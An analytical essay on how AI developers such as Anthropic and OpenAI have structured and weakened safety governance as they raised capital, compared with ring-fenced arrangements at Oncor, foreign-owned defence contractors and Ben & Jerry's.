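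Anthropic sought stockholders' approval for that share before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. This reading fits the limited vote that employees' Class E stock has, according to Anthropic's cover page. The cover page does not state the majority needed to override the trust, and Libnanews reports only that the trust's stock has its own conditions for amendment. It is unconfirmed whether the 85% requirement survived the listing.

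The founders would have about 57.6% of the votes in any override that counted votes in the usual way, and everyone else would have 42.4%. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. They also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company's 17 billion shares as non-voting stock, which leaves at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares. The founders own roughly 15% of these, which gives them about 7.5% of the total vote (15% of the remaining 49.9%).

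The table applies these numbers to three possible rules. None is confirmed as the rule in Anthropic's charter, and all three leave out the employees' Class E votes.

| If an override needed | The founders would still need | As a share of everyone else's votes |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | Nothing | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 9.1% of the total | About 21% |
| 85% | 27.4% of the total | About 65% |

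Outside stockholders could not reach any of these totals without the founders, so an investor who wanted to abolish the trust would need their help. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together have enough votes, the Class E votes replace some or all of the outside votes in the last column. The founders would first have to agree among themselves. If overriding the trust is one of the decisions that reportedly take more than four of the seven, a minority of the founders could block it.

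Delaware law also complicates an override. Under section 242(b), a charter amendment normally starts with a board resolution, and a class of stock gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust elects most of the board and owns all the Class T stock, so it would have two chances to resist an ordinary amendment. For the failsafe to work, Anthropic's agreements presumably require the trustees to cooperate or hand over their share, though this is an inference from the statute. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, does confirm that the prospectus discusses what would happen if the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

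There is a good argument for an override. The trustees choose their own successors, and without an override nobody could remove a group that had become incompetent or had fallen under the influence of a rival or a government. Employees are also well placed to notice if the trust is doing harm, because they understand the technology better than most investors.

The override protects better against bad trustees than against reckless founders, because the trust is supposed to oversee managers and several founders are managers. Suppose directors elected by the trust block a release the founders want. The founders could ask employees to help them remove the trust's powers, and both groups own stock that might rise if the model were released. Trustees who knew this might avoid the confrontation.

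### Dropping PBC status

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). The board must first propose the change, and stockholders must then approve it. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the stock, but since 2020 a majority of the outstanding voting stock has been enough, unless the charter requires more. A PBC can reach the same result by merging into an ordinary corporation.

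At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would satisfy the default requirement for stockholders, but they would also need the approval of the board, which they do not control alone. At OpenAI, the change would require amending the charter's public benefit article, which needs the nonprofit's consent.

Musk's xAI had no trust or nonprofit that could stop it from dropping its benefit corporation status, Nevada's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had started with that status but had given it up by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. xAI didn't announce the change, so it went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

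The change may have made little difference to how xAI treated safety, because a benefit corporation's directors have so much freedom anyway. But it is a clear example of the people in control dropping a public-minded legal form when they no longer wanted it.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor had the right to vote on the decision or veto it. The directors did not say publicly what Altman had concealed, then or in the days that followed.

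Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

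Altman returned five days after his dismissal. TIME attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

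Microsoft could do this without a board seat because it had computing power, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough money to hire the whole staff. That made it practical for the employees to carry out their threat to leave. If the directors had held firm, they would have kept control of a company with few people left to run it. They had the legal power, but to use it successfully they also needed a credible successor, employees willing to stay, and a supplier that would not help those employees leave.

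The board may instead have misused its power, in which case the pressure corrected a mistake. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors acted within their discretion, but they dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of research. The review also found that they acted hastily, without a full investigation, advance warning to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. On this reading, the decision that employees and Microsoft defeated was not a safety decision.

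Toner has replied that Altman withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the dismissal did have something to do with safety, since a board cannot oversee risks when it does not trust what it is told. These accounts are hard to judge between because OpenAI released only a summary of the review. The directors may well have had a good reason to dismiss Altman but handled it badly. Their silence was probably their most damaging mistake, because employees had to choose between a popular leader and an accusation without details. A board that could show its staff a failed safety test might have kept more of their support.

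Anthropic assured its investors and customers that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a similar crisis was possible. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic employees who sided with the founders could instead vote to strip the trust of its power over the board.

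## What happened to the protections as companies raised more money?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up important promises as they raised more money. OpenAI ended its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, after investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, but no known document connects that decision to an investor, and the company blamed competition. Other protections survived or grew, mostly because attorneys general or Anthropic's founders wanted them.

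Each change has three possible explanations: investors demanded it, competition with other developers made the old promise too hard to keep, or regulators or courts forced it. AI companies raise money so often that almost any change will fall close to a funding round. Close timing therefore doesn't show that a funding round led to a change unless a document also links the two.

### OpenAI's profit cap

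When OpenAI first took money from investors in 2019, it capped their returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that the company had not disclosed the details of the caps then in force.

The cap was mainly a promise about who would get rich from AGI, but it could also make an investor more cautious. Suppose the $10 million stake is already worth $1 billion, the most the cap allows the investor to receive, and OpenAI has a flawed model ready. Holding the model back leaves the stake at $1 billion. Releasing it has an even chance of tripling the stake's value or wiping it out. Without a cap, the stake would be worth $1.5 billion on average after a release, so an investor who doesn't mind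 risk would want the release. With the cap, the investor would get $1 billion if the release goes well and nothing if it goes badly, an average of $0.5 billion, and would rather wait.

This works only when the stake's value is near the cap. If the stake were worth $100 million, a successful release would raise it to $300 million, still well below the limit. The investor would therefore favour the release just as an ordinary stockholder would. A hundredfold cap is so high that it probably did little to reduce day-to-day pressure from investors.

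### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced another round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The full contracts are not public.

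These conditions are the best evidence at either company that investors pushed for a change in structure. Missing SoftBank's deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, whatever its directors thought of the cap. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it proposed the restructuring in December 2024, writing that investors providing so much capital needed conventional stock.

OpenAI also cited competition, arguing in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. The two explanations overlap, because OpenAI needed the money largely to keep up with its rivals. Competition can explain why OpenAI wanted $40 billion, but not why the investors' deal made half of that sum depend on a new structure.

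Investors seem to have cared more about the cap than about the nonprofit's control. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and SoftBank still paid the rest of its investment that December, according to press reports. If SoftBank had insisted on a company without a controlling nonprofit, it would have had a reason to withhold that payment. This is an inference from SoftBank's actions, since neither side has published the negotiations.

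### What the attorneys general restored

Intervention by regulators best explains why some controls survived. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder, and would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain compares that plan with the structure OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025, and counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The concessions include the mission-only rule on safety, the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, and the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors.

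OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed SoftBank's deadline for restructuring, and it needed both attorneys general not to object before then. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to make concessions, so the investors' condition may have helped the regulators too. Courts probably mattered less, since a judge had refused to block the restructuring before the trial of Elon Musk's suit.

The attorneys general also made OpenAI PBC adopt the principles in the OpenAI Charter. One of them is a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

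The nonprofit did not regain all of its old powers. OpenAI had reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, but the new structure does not give it that right. Not For Private Gain calls this regrettable but acknowledges that the right would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

According to Not For Private Gain, other stockholders can remove directors of OpenAI PBC by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit received 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%, which left 47% for everyone else. If all these shares carry equal votes, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take the votes of Microsoft and of holders of about 40 of the remaining 47 percentage points.

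### The nonprofit's 26%

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit owned about 2% of the for-profit company, according to 2023 reporting, and had a right to all profits above the caps. In January 2025, press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation. The nonprofit ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion.

Part of that increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. The final figures imply that the company was worth $500 billion, so a 9% to 19% share would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The rest came from a larger share, and it is unclear whether the attorneys general, public criticism or OpenAI itself was responsible for that.

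Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, a figure invented for this example. If OpenAI paid its owners $800 billion over its lifetime and nobody reached a cap, the nonprofit would get $16 billion from the old 2% and $208 billion from the new 26%. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the old terms and would get $780 billion under the new ones. The break-even point is a payout of about $1.35 trillion, where 26% of the total and the amount above the caps are both about $350 billion.

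The nonprofit is therefore better off in ordinary futures but worse off if AGI creates enormous wealth, the outcome the cap was meant for. Outsiders can't calculate the break-even point without knowing the actual caps.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if the value of OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, an average of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee. For now the effect is probably small, because a six-month delay will rarely decide whether a stock rises tenfold in 15 years. It would be much stronger if the deadline were near and the price just below the target.

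### Anthropic's first $141 billion

Anthropic's founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars after leaving OpenAI (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). By October 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion (Observer, *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances*, 2025). A month later, Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*).

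Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). It reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which cites CNBC. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $112.4 billion in cash.

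The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained power over the board during these years. Its founding documents tied some of its seats to fundraising milestones, so in this case the link between more money and a stronger protection is documented. Zinner traces the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to Anthropic's charter of February 2026. It is unclear whether a date or a milestone triggered this right. Investors probably did not demand it, since a board majority for the trust gives them less say.

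FTX's bankruptcy shows why such protections belong in a charter. The cryptocurrency exchange, an early investor in Anthropic, owned roughly 8% of the company, and its estate sold the stake to institutional investors in 2024, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an account on the investor site Augment. An informal understanding with FTX about safety would not have bound the buyers, but a charter binds whoever owns the stock.

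### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety framework to link a model's capabilities to required safeguards. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stronger defences against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the original policy with its 2026 replacement. It explains that Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

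The pledge always had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge when it took effect on February 24. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter ones for future models, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The policy states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

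Suppose Anthropic's next model is so capable that the old policy would have required defences against government spies, and those defences will take nine months to build. Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until they were ready or invoke the policy's escape clause. The new policy allows it to release the model and explain the missing defences in a Risk Report, a public assessment that it must publish every three to six months.

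The new policy gives the trust a role in some of these decisions. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, according to Williams and Freund. Approving a report is not quite the same as approving a release, but it gives the trustees more say than the advance notice they reportedly get of launches.

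Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its own progress. If a rival has more effective safeguards at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match them.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that one developer can't make AI safe by stopping alone. If it paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

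- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, particularly in biology.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organization RAND described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

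In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the rewritten policy basically gives up on hard commitments. He thinks Anthropic now decides whether a model's benefits exceed its risks using arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, and they still think it makes a dangerous release more likely, but they came to prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

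The critics have a good point that Anthropic now sets its own goals, grades its own progress and usually decides what to remove from its reports. Outside review of those reports is required only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Competition is the best-documented explanation for the rewrite, because Anthropic gave it in the policy itself. But this is the company's own explanation, and Anthropic gave up the pledge before facing the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead. It admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

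The only evidence that investors demanded the policy rewrite is its timing. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on February 12, twelve days before the new policy took effect. No published document shows an investor asking for the rewrite, but investors would have had a reason to welcome it, since a pause could have cost them a lot of money.

Regulation is a weak explanation for why Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 had just made a developer's published framework enforceable, which might have encouraged Anthropic to promise less. But Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it did not need to weaken the policy to reduce its legal risk. Anthropic itself complains that governments have done too little.

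If competition rather than investor demands was the real obstacle, Anthropic should accept when rivals offer to slow down together. Its new policy includes commitments that apply if it can be confident that other developers are taking similar precautions, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow its progress. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone. This fits the competition explanation, though a conditional promise requires little of Anthropic until rivals agree.

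Removing the pledge made pauses voluntary, though Anthropic still stopped some risky training for several weeks that August. The policy is also easy to change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic also committed to spending heavily on computing power. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described a draft prospectus that put expected spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80% of it either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By November 2, the company had reported commitments of $895.4 billion as of the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The two totals do not cover the same contracts, but some individual contracts had also grown, including Microsoft's, whose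 minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

The new total was nearly seven times the $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments. Of that total, $681.6 billion is firm, and the other $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. About $447.5 billion of the total falls due by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045.

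Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). If revenue stayed at that rate, the company would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030, roughly $103 billion less than its computing bills. Its cash and the proceeds of its listing, about $249 billion in total, would cover that gap and leave $146 billion for all its other costs. If a long pause permanently cut revenue in half, the gap would be about $275 billion, and the money would run out.

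Signing these contracts made a long pause harder for Anthropic to afford, though it did not change a safety rule. Competition again best explains why the company signed them. Anthropic told investors that access to computing power is becoming the main limit on AI development. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it had to spend $5 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. Suppliers profit from the long contracts, but there is no sign that they forced Anthropic to sign them.

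### The listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and investors wanted several times as many shares as were available. Including the private sale to technology companies, the listing raised more than $107 billion for between 7% and 8% of the company.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because of Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public benefit. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned in a draft of its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with stockholders' financial interests, even in the long term. Nobody can know what an ordinary corporation with the same business would have sold for, but any discount was small enough for Anthropic to raise its price.

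The listing did lead to one major governance change, the founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic linked the two in its October filing, saying it would issue the share immediately before completing the offering. But investors had no obvious reason to ask for a share that outvotes them, and no regulator is known to have required it. The founders most likely wanted to keep control once the public could buy voting stock. The share protects the company from its new investors, but it also strengthens the founders against the trust.

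Investors may have influenced Anthropic's language more than its rules. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus downplays both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. That is one commentator's judgment, and the prospectus also contains blunt warnings. Mint reports that it raises the possibility of new bioweapons and of AI that humans can neither understand nor control.

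On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). This sounded much like the old pledge. But because he made the promise in a post on X rather than in the charter or the Responsible Scaling Policy, stockholders and the public would struggle to hold the company to it.

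Some safety advocates still objected to the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that an open letter that week called it a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters.

### Investors, competitors or regulators?

| Date | Capital raised | Protection weakened | Protection kept or added | Source |
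|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI | $1 billion from Microsoft | Investors could now profit from OpenAI's work | Profit cap, and a duty to put the mission first | OpenAI's operating agreement |
| 2023, Anthropic | Series C round | None known | The trust, with a growing number of board seats | Morley and colleagues |
| October 2024, OpenAI | $6.6 billion | None yet, but the deal depended on restructuring | Profit cap and nonprofit control stayed | Press reports |
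| March 2025, OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | None yet, but half the money depended on restructuring | Profit cap and nonprofit control stayed | SoftBank's disclosure |
| October 2025, OpenAI | No new round, but OpenAI met SoftBank's condition | Profit cap, nonprofit governance of AGI, and the mission's priority outside safety and security | Safety committee, mission-only rule on safety, and the nonprofit's right to appoint directors | Not For Private Gain |
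| February 2026, Anthropic | $30 billion | Pledge to pause, and some future security standards | Existing safeguards, Risk Reports, and the trust's right to elect four directors | Williams and Freund; Zinner |
| November 2026, Anthropic | More than $107 billion | The trust's position against the founders | The trust's board majority, and non-voting stock for business partners | Anthropic; Mowshowitz |

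Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted limits on their votes more readily than limits on their profits. SoftBank invested although a nonprofit would choose OpenAI's directors, and public investors bought Anthropic stock even though the founders can always outvote them. Neither company now caps what its stockholders can earn. Two companies are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that investors will tolerate an independent board as long as they expect to make a lot of money, and might be less tolerant if the board cost them a lot.

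The two companies' safety frameworks offer better evidence for competition as a cause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic followed the same reasoning when it rewrote its framework ten months later. The companies had different lead investors and very different boards, so a shared fear of falling behind explains the similarity better than the demands of any one investor. However, investors in both companies may have wanted the same thing.

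Some changes fit none of the three explanations. Anthropic's founders seem to have wanted their controlling share for themselves, and xAI dropped its benefit corporation status without any known demand from an investor or regulator. The people who run a company can weaken a protection because they prefer to.

Better evidence on why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February would have to come from inside the company, such as from board minutes or correspondence with investors before the $30 billion round. A draft of the new policy from before the funding talks began would count against the idea that investors demanded the change. A request from an investor to remove the pledge would document a link between the funding round and the rewrite, beyond their coinciding in time.

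OpenAI may soon provide another test. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI is reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's success has increased the pressure on OpenAI to list quickly. To list, OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus, which should show whether the nonprofit's controlling stock and the safety committee's contract have changed. If either has, the terms of the new financing may explain why.

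## How have older arrangements of this kind fared?

Companies in other industries have kept owners out of certain decisions for decades, and the arrangements enforced by a government agency have generally lasted best. The Texas electricity company Oncor stayed healthy while its parent went bankrupt, and American defence contractors do secret work that their foreign owners are not allowed to see. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's relied instead on a contract with the company that bought it, and in August 2026 a judge ruled that its independent directors could not sue on its behalf. DeepMind never got the independence it wanted from Google. Danish foundations have controlled companies for generations, but their main aim has been to keep those companies in business.

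### Oncor and its bankrupt parent

Oncor carries electricity over about 119,000 miles of lines, according to TCAP, a group of Texas cities that buys power together. In 2007 private equity investors bought its parent, TXU, largely with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. If the parent had run short of cash, it might have used Oncor's money to pay its lenders or pulled Oncor into bankruptcy. Customers could then have faced higher bills or worse maintenance.

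The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the state's utility commissioners insisted on a ring fence around Oncor. The settlement in *Docket No. 34077* had the support of the buyers, the commission's staff, the State of Texas, cities, industrial customers, an electricians' union and consumer groups. In its *Order on Rehearing*, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the buyout as modified by that settlement, so the protections were backed by a regulator's order as well as the parties' signatures.

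Oncor kept its own accounts and debts and did not guarantee its parent's borrowing. Most of its directors were independent, and they could hold back dividends if the company needed the money. An outside investor also bought 19.75% of Oncor. That investor had its own reason to watch the parent, because it would have lost almost $200 million if the parent had taken $1 billion out of Oncor for itself alone.

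Energy Future went bankrupt in 2014. The Public Utility Commission of Texas later found that the "robust ring fence" had kept Oncor out of more than three years of bankruptcy proceedings. The commission was judging its own work, but it is a matter of record that Oncor never became a party to the case.

Oncor's sale then tested the ring fence. The first proposed buyer was a group led by the Hunt family of Dallas, and opponents argued that its plan would discard the existing protections. The next bidder, NextEra, objected to keeping an independent board majority with power over dividends. The Public Utility Commission of Texas refused that sale as contrary to the public interest in its April 2017 *Order*. According to ABI's *Texas Regulators Approve Sempra’s $9.45 Billion Oncor Buyout*, the regulators killed both earlier deals before approving Sempra's $9.45 billion purchase of an 80% stake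 in 2018. Sempra had to accept a long list of commitments.

Oncor's customers covered its costs and its parent wanted cash from it, whereas AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need cash from their investors. Oncor's regulator could also check compliance by reading accounts, but deciding whether a model is safe takes technical judgment. That regulator had power over Oncor's prices and ownership, and no AI regulator has comparable power over a developer.

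### Defence contractors with foreign owners

Foreign companies own some of the Pentagon's important suppliers, including the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems. The US government can decide whether such a purchase goes ahead through its review of foreign investment. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then enforces separate rules that keep the owner away from classified information for as long as it owns the contractor.

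Under a **proxy agreement**, the owner transfers its voting rights to at least three American citizens who have security clearances and no earlier ties to either company. They run the contractor, and the owner has a say in only a few matters, such as selling the business, mortgaging its assets or filing for bankruptcy. A **special security agreement** lets the owner put representatives on the board, but government-approved outside directors must outnumber them. The contractor may then need extra permission to handle the most sensitive secrets. Both agreements require a security committee of cleared directors and managers, controls on visits and communications with the owner, and a yearly report to the agency.

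BAE's arrangement survived a scandal. In 2010 the British parent pleaded guilty in an American court to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million fine. Its American subsidiary, which has a special security agreement, kept working for the Pentagon.

Government enforcement has also failed at times. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. Officials at one contractor told the auditors that the company had access to classified information for at least six months before protections against its foreign owner were in place.

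The owner usually has a strong financial reason to respect the separation. Suppose a foreign company pays $2 billion for a contractor that gets 70% of its revenue from classified work. If the owner pressed the staff for secrets, the agency could suspend the contractor's clearance for new classified contracts, and the owner could lose much of the business it bought. But an investor in an AI developer has a financial reason to interfere if a weaker safety rule would bring a profitable model to market sooner.

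Employees of a defence contractor usually know what the owner may not see, because officials classify information and mark the documents. Protected matters are much harder to identify at an AI company, where nobody marks a board's decision about a model as a safety decision before the directors discuss it. Proxy holders are also meant to run an ordinary profitable business while guarding its secrets, and they don't have to give up a finished product because it might harm the public.

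### Ben & Jerry's after its sale

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give a board of eleven "primary responsibility" for the subsidiary's social mission and the integrity of the brand. Seven of the members were independent directors who would choose their own successors, much as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do. An investment group called Meadowbrook Lane named two others, Unilever named one, and the chief executive had the last seat. The board could stop the chief executive from launching products, changing their standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

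Most of the detailed evidence about what followed comes from people suing Unilever. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) credits the independent board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. It also quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on the board's durability: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

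The arrangement came under severe strain in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop doing business in the West Bank. Fortune (2022) reported that the Israeli businessman who made its ice cream there sued the company, and that a group of investors sued Unilever. Several American state pension funds sold Unilever stock or cut their business with the company. The title of Fried and Reiter's paper on AI governance refers to this kind of danger to investors.

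Unilever then sold the brand's rights in the area without the board's consent. The directors sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and, according to Fortune (2024), to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair chose. In the investors' separate case, a judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. On that reading, the independent directors could adopt a policy but needed Unilever to carry it out.

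**The second lawsuit** began in November 2024 and is about censorship, money and seats on the board. The plaintiffs allege that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post that mentioned Donald Trump. They also claim that a Unilever executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, to "fix your board" or lose his job. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever also argues the social mission must remain nonpartisan.

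The owner also paid for the brand's charity. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years when Unilever demanded its first audit. According to the plaintiffs, Unilever held back most of a year's funding until the audit ended. The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026, saying its funding had stopped. Magnum, which took over Unilever's ice cream brands in December 2025, replied that it was committed to paying (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). By July the foundation warned that its operations were at risk (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

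Magnum changed the board through eligibility rules. Within days of the spin-off, it introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The term limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that disqualifying a sitting director amounts to removing one, which the merger agreement forbids unless the other directors request it. Magnum says its changes follow the agreement and standard corporate practice.

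On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the agreement lists all of the board's powers and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The former directors can still challenge the eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. The judge did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

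The buyers and sellers apparently considered enforcement in 2000. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Judging by the number of seats, these were probably the two directors named by Meadowbrook Lane. The right belonged to those two seats, so nobody could use it if they were empty, and it is unclear whether anyone still held it by the time of the dispute.

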